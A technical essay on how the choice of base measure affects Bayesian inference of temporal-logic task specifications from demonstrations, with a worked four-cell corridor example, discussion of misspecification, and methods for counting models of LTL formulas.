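# Choosing a base measure for the size of a behavioural specification

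## Specifications, demonstrations and why size enters the inference

Specification inference is the problem of working out, from a few correct examples of a task, which behaviours count as doing it correctly. For example, someone shows a robot how to set a table, and the robot's software has to infer the rule behind the demonstration so that it can follow the same rule at another table. A few examples always fit many rules. Other things being equal, many probabilistic methods choose the rule that the fewest behaviours satisfy. Probability theory gives a good reason for this choice, but that reason presupposes a way of counting behaviours. Researchers have used several, and these do not always rank rules in the same order.

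### Traces, labels and specifications

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. A robot moves one tile at a time on a grid, going north, south, east or west. Yellow tiles recharge it, red tiles are lava, blue tiles are water and brown tiles dry it off. The robot should reach a yellow tile without touching red, and if it has stepped on blue, it must visit brown before it recharges. It already has the rules about lava and recharging, and a human operator gives five demonstrations to convey the rule about drying off.

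The robot's position at one moment is a state. The dynamics of the grid are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and the action taken. A policy is the agent's way of choosing actions. One episode produces a trace, or trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions over a fixed number of steps. Most conceivable sequences never occur, because the robot cannot jump from one corner of the grid to the other. A feasible trajectory is one that the dynamics can produce from the start state.

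Rules about lava and water do not involve coordinates, so a labelling function turns a trace into a label sequence by replacing each state with the propositions that are true in it, such as "on red". Two routes across different brown tiles can have the same label sequence.

A specification is the set of traces that count as doing the task correctly. People usually write it as a formula, often in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about sequences with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". For example, "always not red, and eventually yellow" describes the part of the task that the robot already knows. In the table-setting task from *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019), one requirement is that the small plate stays off the table until the large plate is on it. The formula is only a name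 for the set, and two formulas that look quite different can name the same set.

The more familiar way to describe a task to a learning system is a reward function, which adds up a score over the states visited. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues fitted one to the recharging task, leaving out the water. A robot maximising this reward behaved well on the original grid but crossed the lava when a single recharge tile was removed. A specification that excludes lava applies on both grids. It can also refer to history, which the drying rule needs because whether the robot may enter a yellow tile depends on where it has been.

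### From Bayes' rule to the size principle

Write D for the demonstrations and S for a candidate specification. Bayes' rule gives

P(S | D) ∝ P(S) × P(D | S).

The prior P(S) is the plausibility of the specification S before any demonstrations. The likelihood P(D | S) is the probability of seeing the demonstrations D if S is the true rule. To compute the likelihood, the learner needs a model of how the demonstrations were produced.

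Here is the simplest account. Before considering any specification, fix a weighting m over all traces, with total weight 1. This is the base measure. The demonstrator draws traces according to m, throws away any that violate S, and shows the first one that satisfies it. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance of showing a particular trace x is then

p(x | S) = m(x) / m(S) if x is in S, and 0 otherwise,

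where m(S), the total weight of the traces in S, is the size of the specification. For n independent demonstrations the likelihood is the product of the n values m(x), divided by m(S) to the power n. Now take a rival specification T that also contains every demonstration. The product of the m(x) is the same for both, so it cancels, leaving

P(D | S) / P(D | T) = (m(T) / m(S))ⁿ.

Under the size principle, a specification half the size of its rival gains a factor of two with each demonstration, or 32 after five. The base measure affects the comparison only through the two sizes, so it makes no difference whether the operator took a common route or a very odd one, as long as both specifications allow it.

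The derivation assumes that the demonstrator always satisfies the specification. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues allow for one who satisfies it only with some probability. They choose the distribution over traces that assumes the least beyond the dynamics and this success rate. Under it, a satisfying trace x has probability m(x) times the success rate, divided by m(S), where m is the distribution over traces that uniformly random actions produce. When the success rate is one, this reduces to the formula above.

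The cancellation also needs the same m under every hypothesis, which is hard to arrange when a planner supplies the probabilities. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) encountered this problem in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, where a robot infers intentions from one to three demonstrations. Suppose someone places a mug on a coaster and keeps it upright throughout. If the planner is given the requirement that the mug stay upright, it proposes upright movements, so nearly all of its samples pass and the requirement seems easy to satisfy. Yet few of the efficient ways to get a mug onto a coaster may keep it upright, and that rarity is the evidence that the person intended to do so. Zandonati and colleagues write that one would ideally score every specification against the same weakly constrained set of proposals.

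In practice, too few of those proposals would satisfy a demanding specification, so the method adds requirements in stages: put the mug down, put it on the coaster, keep it upright. At each stage it estimates the fraction of low-cost executions that also meet the next requirement, then multiplies the fractions. If a fifth of the put-downs land on the coaster and a twentieth of those stay upright, the full specification keeps a hundredth of the original weight (own illustration). The estimates still depend on the planner, because each stage uses samples generated under a different specification. The goal is to estimate m(S) under a common base measure that gives low-cost movements more weight.

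### The number game

The principle is older than its use in robotics. Joshua Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (2000) applied it to a game in which the player sees a few whole numbers up to 100 that fit a hidden rule and judges which others fit. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, the eight people in the experiment overwhelmingly generalised to the powers of two, although "even numbers" fits the examples just as well. Tenenbaum's likelihood for n examples is 1/|h|ⁿ, where the base measure is a plain count, so |h| is how many numbers the hypothesis contains.

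*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) counts seven powers of two in this range and fifty even numbers. One example therefore favours the powers of two by about 7 to 1, and four examples by about 2,600 to 1 (own calculation). Four draws from the even numbers would be very unlikely to produce only powers of two. The paper also cites Tenenbaum's later work with Thomas Griffiths for the principle.

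Size alone is not enough to infer the right set, however. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" also fits the four examples, and because it has only five members, its likelihood is 3.8 times that of the full set (own calculation). The smallest consistent set contains only the examples, so a learner guided by size alone would never generalise. The prior has to rule out such contrived sets or make them very improbable. In the robot's case, much of this restriction comes from the grammar that generates candidate formulas. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues searched 930 specifications, a tiny fraction of the possible sets of traces.

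### Strong and weak sampling

The argument so far assumes that the demonstrator draws from inside the true set, which psychologists call strong sampling. Under the alternative, weak sampling, the examples arise without regard to the specification, and someone then reports whether each one satisfies it. For example, a robot might wander at random while its owner marks some of the episodes as acceptable. The probability that trace x occurs and is marked acceptable is m(x) if x is in S, and 0 otherwise. This probability is not divided by m(S), so all specifications that fit the marked traces have the same likelihood, whatever their size and however many traces there are. The learner can use only the prior and the elimination of inconsistent candidates.

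In *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, Navarro, Dry and Lee (2012) treat strong and weak sampling as extremes and develop a model that allows intermediate cases. A rough calculation suggests that a partial departure from strong sampling reduces the advantage of a smaller specification less than one might expect. Suppose that half the examples come from inside the set and half are arbitrary traces that passed a check, with no record of which are which. For specifications of size 0.1 and 0.2, the smaller one's advantage falls from a factor of 2 to about 1.83 per example, or from 32 to about 21 after five examples (own calculation).

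The evidence on which assumption people make is mixed. In Tenenbaum's experiment, the size-based model accounted for 91% of the variance in people's judgements and a model with a yes-or-no likelihood accounted for 74%. The yes-or-no model fitted judgements well after one example but did not capture how they sharpened after four. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when the instructions made strong sampling explicit, but not consistently even then. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, returned to the number game with 255 sets of one to four examples and found less support for the principle. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 the worst, their standard size-based model had a mean divergence from human answers of 0.36, and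 a yes-or-no version had 0.33. The size-based model did better, at 0.30, only after they tuned its preference for mathematical rules over intervals. Their collection includes single-number sets, where size affects the inference least, so the result does not establish what happens as examples accumulate.

Language models do not reliably apply the principle on their own either. Padmanabhan and colleagues found no strong sign of it in five models of the GPT-4o generation when the prompt only posed the question, but they did find an effect when the prompt also listed the properties of each number.

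For someone designing a learner, how the examples were produced matters more than human habits. A person demonstrating a task is trying to satisfy the rule, so strong sampling is the natural starting point. Shah and colleagues compared the two assumptions on a simulated task in which an agent had to visit four places in a fixed order while avoiding threats. The size-blind likelihood favoured simple, uninformative formulas that every demonstration satisfied. The size-sensitive likelihood recovered more of the true specification, although it measured size by counting the formula's clauses, not by weighting traces.

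### Size without counting

Counting members is such a natural way to measure the size of a hypothesis about the numbers up to 100 that it hardly looks like a choice. It is no longer natural when the hypotheses are categories of things in the world. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, studied how people learn what a new word refers to. If a speaker calls three Dalmatians "feps", the word might mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals. The size principle favours Dalmatians, the smallest category, but people don't judge the sizes of these categories by counting the animals in them.

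Xu and Tenenbaum used a substitute. They asked adults to rate the similarity of the objects in the experiment and built a tree from the ratings, with similar objects joining low down and dissimilar ones higher up. The height of a category's node, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is the average dissimilarity of its members. Their likelihood for n examples is

(1 / (height + 0.05))ⁿ,

where the small constant prevents division by zero at the bottom of the tree. They justified height as a psychologically plausible stand-in for a true size that they had no way of knowing.

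On this scale a category is small when its members resemble one another, however many there are. A billion near-identical ants could form a smaller category than a dozen assorted vehicles. Height is not strictly a measure either, because the heights of separate categories do not add up. Two separate categories at heights 0.3 and 0.4 can merge into one at height 0.5, whereas a measure would give the merged category at least 0.7 (own example). As with a measure, though, a category's height is never less than that of any category inside it.

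The experiments with children also bear on what n, the exponent in the size principle, should count. Preschoolers who heard one object named three times extended the word to other objects of the same everyday kind, such as other dogs, 40% of the time. Those who heard three very similar objects named once each did so 6% of the time. The exponent is the number of independent examples, so showing a robot the same demonstration three times should not cube the odds.

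### Nested and incomparable specifications

How much, then, can the choice of base measure change? That depends on how the two specifications overlap.

Two specifications are nested if one set contains the other. Suppose every trace in S is also in T. The traces of T are those in S together with those in T but outside S, so

m(T) = m(S) + m(T outside S) ≥ m(S).

The last term cannot be negative for any m, so no base measure can make a set smaller than one it contains. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove this as a lemma about random actions and note that the argument works for any fixed distribution. The result also saves computation, because among nested specifications that fit the same demonstrations, only the smallest can be selected. Their search had to compute sizes for just 172 of the 930 candidates.

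The strength of the preference is another matter. The likelihood ratio in favour of S is

(1 + m(T outside S) / m(S))ⁿ,

and depending on m this can be enormous or exactly 1. Compare "reach yellow without touching red" with "reach yellow", on a grid where a wall surrounds the lava. No feasible trajectory touches red. A base measure confined to feasible trajectories gives no weight to the difference between the two specifications, so a thousand demonstrations leave the odds between them where the prior put them. A measure that also gives weight to impossible sequences keeps strengthening the case for a lava rule with every demonstration. The first answer seems the better one if the question is what the demonstrator had in mind, since nobody shows any care about lava by staying out of a place they could not have entered.

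Two specifications S and T are incomparable when each contains traces that the other lacks, and which one is smaller then depends on the base measure. For any such pair, some base measure that gives every trace positive weight makes S smaller, and another makes T smaller. "Never touch red" and "get dry before recharging" are incomparable, because a robot that crosses lava without getting wet satisfies only the drying rule, while one that avoids lava but goes straight from water to a recharge tile satisfies only the lava rule.

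There are finitely many traces of a fixed length. We pick one that is in T but not in S, give it weight 1 − ε with ε below one half, and spread the remaining ε evenly over all the other traces. S is then smaller than T, because S has size at most ε and T has size at least 1 − ε. Picking a trace that is in S but not in T reverses the order. With ε = 0.01, each demonstration that fits both specifications favours the smaller one by at least 99 to 1, and the choice of trace determines which one that is. Mixing the two measures in the right proportion makes S and T equal in size.

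Choosing the measure m can make either set in an incomparable pair the larger one, but not always for several pairs at once. Take four traces a, b, c and d, and the sets {a, b}, {c, d}, {a, c} and {b, d}. The sizes of the first two sets add up to the same total as the sizes of the last two, so no measure can make both of the first two larger than both of the last two. This remains true if we add one shared trace to all four sets so that a single demonstration fits them all (own example). A pool of candidate formulas usually still contains many incomparable pairs, and for each of them the data cannot favour either formula through the size principle until someone has chosen m.

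### The candidate measures

The simplest choice gives every label sequence the same weight, whether or not the world can produce it. Another counts only the trajectories that the dynamics allow. One can also weight each trace by how often uniformly random actions produce it. Size is then the random-action probability, the chance that an agent acting at random satisfies the specification. Where actions can misfire, some methods treat the agent's choices separately from the world's chance outcomes, because a demonstrator controls only the choices. Others start from nominal behaviour, the distribution of traces expected from a competent agent before the requirement under test is added, and size is then the share of that behaviour which already meets the requirement. Stutter equivalence changes what counts as one behaviour by merging label sequences that differ only in how long each label is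 repeated. The clause count of Shah and colleagues, like the height of a node in a similarity tree, is a score and not a measure on traces. Even in a corridor of four cells, three of the measures can rank the same specifications in three different orders.

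## A four-cell corridor where three measures give three orders

A corridor has four cells in a row, numbered 0 to 3. Cell 0 is red, cell 3 is yellow, and the two cells between them have no colour. An agent starts in cell 1 and makes three moves, each one cell to the left or right. A move into the wall at either end leaves the agent in place. The colours come from the lava and recharge tiles of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, but this world is small enough to work through by hand (own example and calculations throughout).

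A learner watches one demonstration: right, right, right. The demonstrator passes through cell 2, enters cell 3 and stays there against the wall. The learner considers three specifications:

- A: never red
- B: reach yellow
- C: finish on a coloured cell

In LTL, A is "always not red" and B is "eventually yellow". C is "always eventually red or yellow", because at the last step of a finite trace "eventually" can only refer to that step. The demonstration satisfies all three, so with equal priors only their sizes can distinguish them. The pool excludes combinations for now, because "A and B and C" would be smaller than any of the three under every measure below.

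### The eight trajectories

Three moves in two directions give eight trajectories. The last column of the table is for a version of the corridor in which the agent chooses left or right at random, but at each step a draught has a 0.2 chance of pushing it right whatever it chose. The agent therefore moves right with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. "Moves" means the directions the agent actually went, since none of the specifications depends on what it chose.

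| Moves | Cells entered | A: never red | B: reach yellow | C: finish on colour | Probability with draught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, left, left | 0, 0, 0 | no | no | yes | 0.064 |
| left, left, right | 0, 0, 1 | no | no | no | 0.096 |
| left, right, left | 0, 1, 0 | no | no | yes | 0.096 |
| left, right, right | 0, 1, 2 | no | no | no | 0.144 |
| right, left, left | 2, 1, 0 | no | no | yes | 0.096 |
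| right, left, right | 2, 1, 2 | yes | no | no | 0.144 |
| right, right, left | 2, 3, 2 | yes | yes | no | 0.144 |
| right, right, right | 2, 3, 3 | yes | yes | yes | 0.216 |

The feasible size is the number of "yes" entries, which is 3 for A, 2 for B and 4 for C. The size under random actions is the sum of the probabilities beside those entries, which is 0.504 for A, 0.360 for B and 0.472 for C.

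The raw count is the number of label sequences that satisfy a specification, whether or not the corridor can produce them. *A Metric for Linear Temporal Logic* (Íncer Romeo, Lohstroh and colleagues, 2018) measures a formula this way, by the fraction of all conceivable label sequences that satisfy it. After each move, "on red" and "on yellow" can each be true or false, which gives four combinations per step and 4³ = 64 sequences. The start cell is the same in every episode, so it isn't counted. Two of the four combinations avoid red, so A contains 2³ = 8 sequences. Yellow is absent throughout in 8 of the 64, which leaves 56 for B. C restricts only the last step, where three of the four combinations include a colour, so it contains 4² × 3 = 48.

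| Base measure | A | B | C | Smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw label sequences, out of 64 | 8 | 56 | 48 | A, C, B |
| Feasible trajectories, out of 8 | 3 | 2 | 4 | B, A, C |
| Random actions with the draught | 0.504 | 0.360 | 0.472 | B, C, A |

A learner with equal priors therefore picks "never red" if it counts label sequences and "reach yellow" under the other two measures. When any label can follow any other, a "never" rule is hard to satisfy because it applies at every step, whereas a "reach" rule has three chances to come true. In the corridor, the first two moves must be to the right to reach yellow. Avoiding red takes one move to the right and then anything except two moves to the left.

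The raw count still gives the order A, C, B when we remove the 37 of the 64 sequences in which some cell is both red and yellow. The sizes are then 8, 19 and 18 out of 27. The order changes only when we also remove the 19 sequences in which the agent jumps, for example by standing on yellow after one move. The eight remaining trajectories all have different label sequences, so merging does not cause the change.

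The position of C depends on how strong the draught is. If p is the probability of moving right, the sizes are

m(A) = p²(2 − p), m(B) = p², m(C) = (1 − p)²(1 + p) + p³.

A and C are equal when p = 1/√3, or a push about 15.5% of the time. Below that, the order is the same as for the feasible count. Above it, C is smaller than A. Above p = 1/√2, or a push about 41% of the time, C is also smaller than B, which gives a fourth order: C, B, A. A small error in estimating the draught could therefore change the ranking, but no draught makes A smaller than B.

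### How the corridor changes inclusion

As sets of label sequences, neither A nor B contains the other. A sequence with no colours satisfies only A, and "red, no colour, yellow" satisfies only B. But the agent cannot produce "red, no colour, yellow", because if it enters cell 0 on its first move, it is three cells from yellow with two moves left. Every feasible way to reach yellow avoids red, so every row of the table with a "yes" for B also has a "yes" for A.

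Among feasible trajectories, then, B lies inside A, so no weighting of them can make B larger than A, as the raw count does. Three of the six possible orders put B before A, and the draught produces each of them at some strength.

Adding the combination "reach yellow and never red" to the pool makes the consequences clearer, because we can compare it with "reach yellow" alone. Of the 56 label sequences that reach yellow, 7 avoid red, so by raw counting each demonstration favours the stricter rule by 8 to 1, or 512 to 1 after three. By feasible counting, only two trajectories reach yellow and both avoid red, so the ratio stays at 1, as it did with the walled-in lava. Raw counting favours the stricter rule only because it includes 49 sequences that visit both red and yellow, none of which can happen.

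Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, call this relation equivalence relative to an environment. It holds when two formulas agree on every feasible trace, even if they disagree on others. In one of their examples, a simulated taxi picks up a passenger and delivers them. "Eventually deliver" and "eventually pick up, and from then on eventually deliver" are different formulas, but they agree on every feasible trace because the taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up.

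Such pairs are common in their experiments. Their learner compares its current hypothesis with rival formulas and asks a teacher to label a trace on which the two differ. If no such trace exists, it discards the rival without asking. In runs that compared all rivals, smallest formulas first, it discarded about 14 per run as equivalent when any sequence of labels was allowed, and about 310 per run in four simulated environments. The target formulas differed between the two settings, so the environments may not account for the whole gap. Still, a raw count could assign different sizes to the two formulas in many of those 310 pairs, although no episode could tell them apart.

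Inclusion depends on the length of the episode as well as the layout. With a fourth move, the agent can go left, right, right, right, touching red and then reaching yellow. A and B are incomparable again. Each contains 6 of the 16 feasible trajectories, so the feasible count ranks them equally. The raw count now favours A by 15 to 1, up from 7 to 1.

A learner can still work out inclusions from the formulas alone if it uses them only to save work. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues did this with a logic solver and pointed out that the resulting diagram remains valid when the dynamics change. If one formula logically implies another, it does so in every world. The diagram lacks the extra inclusions that a particular world creates, such as B inside A. Missing one slows their method but doesn't change the ranking, because the sizes come from random actions in the actual world.

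It matters more when inclusion is the only criterion. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, use no numerical size. They look for a model, within a limit on its complexity, such that no other fitting model allows a strictly smaller set of sequences. They treat the system as a black box, so the comparison covers all sequences, feasible or not. This criterion accepts any of our three specifications because, as label sets, none contains another. With knowledge of the corridor, it would reject A, since B lies inside A, but B and C would remain tied.

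### Priors and the number of demonstrations

Suppose the learner sees three independent demonstrations, each either "right, right, right" or "right, right, left". Both A and B fit them. Raw counting gives odds of (56/8)³ = 343 to 1 for A over B. Feasible counting gives odds of (3/2)³ = 3.375 to 1 for B over A. Random actions with the draught give 1.4³, or about 2.7 to 1, also for B.

A designer who is stuck with raw counts might try to compensate through the prior. The posterior odds are

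P(A | D) / P(B | D) = P(A) / P(B) × (m(B) / m(A))ⁿ.

The formula includes the prior once and the ratio of sizes n times. Suppose the feasible count is the right measure and A and B are equally plausible beforehand. Raw counting then overstates the support for A by a factor of 7 × 1.5 = 10.5 per demonstration. To correct this, the prior would have to favour B by 10.5 to 1 for one demonstration, about 110 to 1 for two and about 1,158 to 1 for three. The next table shows what happens when the prior is fixed at the value that is right for three demonstrations.

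| Demonstrations | Correct odds | Raw counts with the adjusted prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 for B | 165 to 1 for B |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 for B | 3.4 to 1 for B |
| 4 | 5.1 to 1 for B | 2.1 to 1 for A |
| 6 | 11 to 1 for B | 102 to 1 for A |

The adjusted learner gives B far too much probability at the start, is correct at three demonstrations, and is wrong from the fourth onwards. A larger adjustment only postpones the reversal. A prior that depended on n would be a correction to the likelihood, which is where the mistake was, and would no longer describe what was plausible before the data.

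Statisticians often temper a doubtful likelihood by raising it to a power w, usually below 1, so that each observation counts for less. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews several ways to choose w. Tempering would make the raw learner less overconfident, but the learner would still favour A. With w = 0.5, the factor in favour of A falls from 7 to about 2.6 per demonstration. Only a negative power would reverse the preference, and it would also reverse the order of A and C, which raw counting gets right.

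A wrong measure does less harm when specifications don't compete with each other. Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025), in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, infer rules for arranging objects, such as "all cans are east of the oranges". Their method tests each candidate rule that fits every demonstration, and keeps it if random placements would satisfy it in all the demonstrations with probability below 0.05.

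In the corridor, that test accepts A after two demonstrations under raw counting and four under feasible counting. It accepts B after 23 under raw counting and three under feasible counting. Raw counting, the wrong measure, seriously delays "reach yellow", by twenty demonstrations, but "never red" doesn't replace it.

Cuellar and colleagues compared two base measures as part of their experiment. The method used random placements as its baseline for one group of participants, and arrangements made by people who had received no instructions about patterns for another. Participants rated how well a computer-generated arrangement matched the patterns in their own demonstrations, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. With groups of 20 and 15 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Each person also gave eight demonstrations with several objects in each,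 which may have put most of the intended rules well below the threshold under either baseline.

### When more data repair the error

Under the usual assumptions, evidence corrects a bad prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes the standard convergence result, in which accumulating evidence very probably drives support for false hypotheses towards zero. This result requires correct likelihoods. When the likelihood is wrong, *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses whose predictions are closest to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of true to predicted probability. Jewson notes that the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, but more data generally cannot remove the effect of a misspecified likelihood.

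For specifications, the closest hypothesis is easy to identify. Under the size principle, a single trace outside a specification S eliminates it. If the demonstrator never produces one, the average of −log P(x | S) over the demonstrator's traces is

average of −log m(x) + log m(S).

The first term is the same for every specification, so with enough data, a learner choosing from a finite pool picks the specification that is smallest by the learner's measure among those the demonstrator never violates (own derivation). More data can correct a wrong choice only if the demonstrator sometimes does what the wrong specification forbids.

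The learner that uses raw counts begins by favouring A. Suppose the true rule is C and the demonstrator chooses with equal probability among the four feasible trajectories that finish on a colour. Three of the four touch red, and a single visit to red rules out both A and B, however large the odds in A's favour had become, leaving only C. The probability that A survives three demonstrations is therefore 1/64.

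If the true rule is B, the demonstrator never touches red, so no demonstration can eliminate A. Each demonstration multiplies the odds in A's favour by 7, and after a thousand of them the learner is almost certain of the wrong rule.

The feasible count can also favour the wrong rule, but only temporarily. When the true rule is A, it favours B by 1.5 to 1 per demonstration until the demonstrator goes right, left, right and fails to reach yellow, which rules out B. A demonstrator choosing equally among A's three trajectories does this a third of the time, so the probability that B is still possible after ten demonstrations is less than 2%.

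The same is true of any measure that gives weight to every feasible trajectory and to nothing else. If the demonstrator eventually shows every feasible trajectory that the true rule allows, any surviving rival must contain all of them, so it cannot be smaller than the true rule. At worst, it ties with the true rule because it allows exactly the same feasible behaviour. Getting the draught wrong, for example, distorts the odds only temporarily. In this setting, an error can be permanent only if the measure gives weight to infeasible trajectories.

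That argument assumes that demonstrators use all the freedom their rule allows, but real demonstrators have habits. Someone whose only rule is "never red" might go right every time because it is simple. B and C then fit every demonstration, and a learner using feasible counts becomes steadily more confident in B. The problem comes from assuming that the demonstrator samples from the whole set, so a better count of the set doesn't help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies the counterpart for reward functions and gives exact conditions for how far a demonstrator may depart from a standard model of behaviour before the inferred reward is wrong.

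Random testing does not reliably find such errors. In one set of runs, Roy and Huang stopped their learner early, which left it with 135 wrong hypotheses in the simulated environments. They tested each against up to 300 traces generated by random actions and correctly labelled by a simulated teacher, which exposed 21 of the 135. The rest disagreed with the true rule on at most 0.2% of random traces, so even hundreds of correctly labelled episodes would probably not have revealed the mistake.

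### Changing the situation instead

Ties need a different remedy, because no number of three-move demonstrations can distinguish "reach yellow" from "reach yellow and never red". Reward learning has the same limit. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions can fit equally well even with infinite data. A tie is harmless while the agent stays in the corridor, because both rules permit the same behaviour there. It becomes a problem when the agent moves somewhere the shortest way to yellow crosses red.

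*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained to reach a coin in the video game CoinRun. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "move right" and "reach the coin" led to the same place. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, agents often missed it and went on to the end. They did this less often when some training levels had randomly placed coins. These agents learned from rewards, but when agents learn from demonstrations, the remedy is also to vary the situations until the two rules require different behaviour.

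Learning a constraint from demonstrations raises a similar difficulty. According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), methods for this purpose recover the set of states from which failure is inevitable under the demonstrator's dynamics, which is larger than the set of states that count as failure. A robot that brakes faster or slower than the demonstrator's would need a different set, so the learned constraint doesn't transfer directly.

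One can also choose the situations deliberately. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) repeatedly selects new start and goal states so that the next demonstration will reduce uncertainty about the constraint. In the corridor, allowing a fourth move is enough. A demonstrator who only wants to reach yellow, and is equally likely to take any of the six routes there, goes through red one time in six, so seventeen demonstrations have about a 95% chance of including that route. If the demonstrator also wants to avoid red, the route never appears, and each demonstration favours the stricter rule by 6 to 5.

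## Counting label sequences uniformly

The raw count in the corridor follows a measure that Íncer Romeo and colleagues designed for engineers assembling systems from a library of components. The researchers expected the size of the unmet requirements to indicate how complex the remaining work was. An engineer at that stage may have no model of the world in which the system will run, so the measure uses only the formula and gives every label sequence the same weight.

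### From a formula to a size

The method treats each proposition at each time step as a separate true-or-false variable. For example, "a now, and either b now or a at the next step" involves three variables: a at step 0, b at step 0 and a at step 1. Three of the eight possible assignments satisfy the formula, so its size is 3/8 (own calculation). Variables that the formula does not mention do not change its size, because each one doubles both the number of satisfying sequences and the total number of sequences.

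Equal weights amount to tossing a fair coin for every proposition at every step. If two parts of a formula don't depend on the same proposition at the same step, they are independent, and the size of their conjunction is the product of their sizes. In the formula "a and next a, or not a two steps later", the part "a and next a" has size 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the part "not a two steps later" has size 1/2. The whole formula fails only when both parts fail, which has probability 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, so its size is 5/8.

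The product rule fails when the parts share a variable. For example, "a" and "not a" each have size 1/2, but no sequence satisfies both. In such cases, the program by Íncer Romeo and colleagues passes the formula to a solver that counts the satisfying assignments directly.

They turn each infinite sequence into a number between 0 and 1. With a single proposition, they write 1 for true and 0 for false, put "0." in front and read the result as a binary fraction. The sequences that start with "true" then fill the interval from 1/2 to 1. Those with "true" at the second step fill two intervals, from 1/4 to 1/2 and from 3/4 to 1. The size of a specification is the total length of its intervals. Some pairs of sequences give the same number, such as 0.0111... and 0.1000..., but these numbers have total length zero, so they don't affect the size.

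A density g on the unit interval, with total weight 1, can give sequences unequal weights. The specification's size is then the integral of g over its intervals instead of their total length. Íncer Romeo and colleagues wrote down this weighted version and left it for later work. The weighted version can express any base measure on label sequences of a fixed length, because each sequence has its own interval and g can take any value there (own observation). Uniform counting is the special case in which g is 1 everywhere.

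### The cost of counting

Counting is hard in the worst case because a formula without temporal operators is an ordinary Boolean formula, and counting the solutions of Boolean formulas is complete for #P, the counting version of NP.

In *The Complexity of Counting Models of Linear-time Temporal Logic*, Torfah and Zimmermann (2014) worked out how much harder counting becomes when formulas describe behaviour over time. They counted lassos, which represent infinite sequences as a finite prefix followed by a loop that repeats for ever. The problem is still #P-complete if the input gives the horizon in unary, with one mark per step, but it is complete for the larger class #PSPACE if the horizon is in binary, where a million steps take only 20 digits. They note that existing algorithms for safety formulas take time proportional to the horizon but doubly exponential in the length of the formula.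 They do not consider this a major concern in practice, because specifications are typically short, whereas the models to be counted are large.

In *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting*, Brizzio, Cordy and colleagues (2023) needed counts fast enough to guide a search. Their program, AuRUS, repairs specifications that no controller can satisfy. In one example, an arbiter must eventually grant each request for a shared resource, but must grant nothing while the resource is unavailable. This is impossible if the resource never becomes available. AuRUS mutates and recombines formulas, favouring candidates that a controller can satisfy and that stay close to the original. It measures closeness in meaning as the average of the share of the original's behaviours that the candidate keeps and the share of the candidate's behaviours that the original allowed.

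AuRUS approximates these counts by turning a formula into an automaton and counting paths through it. For the rule "whenever p holds, q holds at the next step", the automaton needs two states, one for when q is due and one for when it isn't. When q is not due, all four label combinations are allowed, and two of them make q due at the next step. When q is due, only the two combinations in which q holds are allowed, and one of them makes q due again. Repeated matrix multiplication then gives 4, 12, 36 and 108 sequences for one to four steps.

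The exact number of lassos of length four is 351, so 108 is a poor estimate. For a learner with four-step traces, however, 108 out of 256 is exactly the share of sequences that do not break the rule within the trace (own observation). On ten sets of 50 random formulas, the approximate counter ranked the formulas in the same order as an exact counter in nine sets and misplaced two formulas in the tenth. It took about 2 seconds per set, compared with roughly 6,000 for the exact counter. But a learner needs accurate ratios as well as the right order. If an approximation inflates the ratio of two sizes by 20%, the odds are wrong by a factor of about 2.5 after five demonstrations (own calculation).

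*ACoRe* (Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2023) used the same counter to resolve conflicts between goals, and one of its examples shows that a uniform count ignores what the propositions mean. A mine pump must be off one step after methane appears and on one step after the water gets high. When both happen together, one goal has to give way, and engineers had proposed a resolution for each choice. Swapping "methane" with "high water" and "pump on" with "pump off" turns each resolution into the other. A uniform count therefore gives them the same size and the same closeness to the original goals, even though one risks a flood and the other an explosion. This is my own observation, and it leaves out a further rule that pumping lowers the water.

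### Sizes of zero and one

As a base measure for inference, the uniform count has a more basic problem with infinite sequences. Consider "p until q", where p and q share no variables and each concerns a single time step. Either q holds now, or p holds now and "p until q" holds from the next step on. Writing x for the size of the whole formula, this gives

x = m(q) + (1 − m(q)) × m(p) × x,

and therefore

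x = m(q) / (1 − m(p)(1 − m(q))),

which is the formula that Íncer Romeo and colleagues give for "until" without a time limit. With fair coins for p and q, the size is 2/3.

"Eventually q" means "true until q". Setting m(p) to 1 in the formula for "p until q" gives m(q) / m(q), so "eventually q" has size 1 whenever q has positive size. In the same way, repeated coin tosses eventually produce heads with probability 1. "Always p" is the negation of "eventually not p", so it has size 0 whenever "not p" has positive size.

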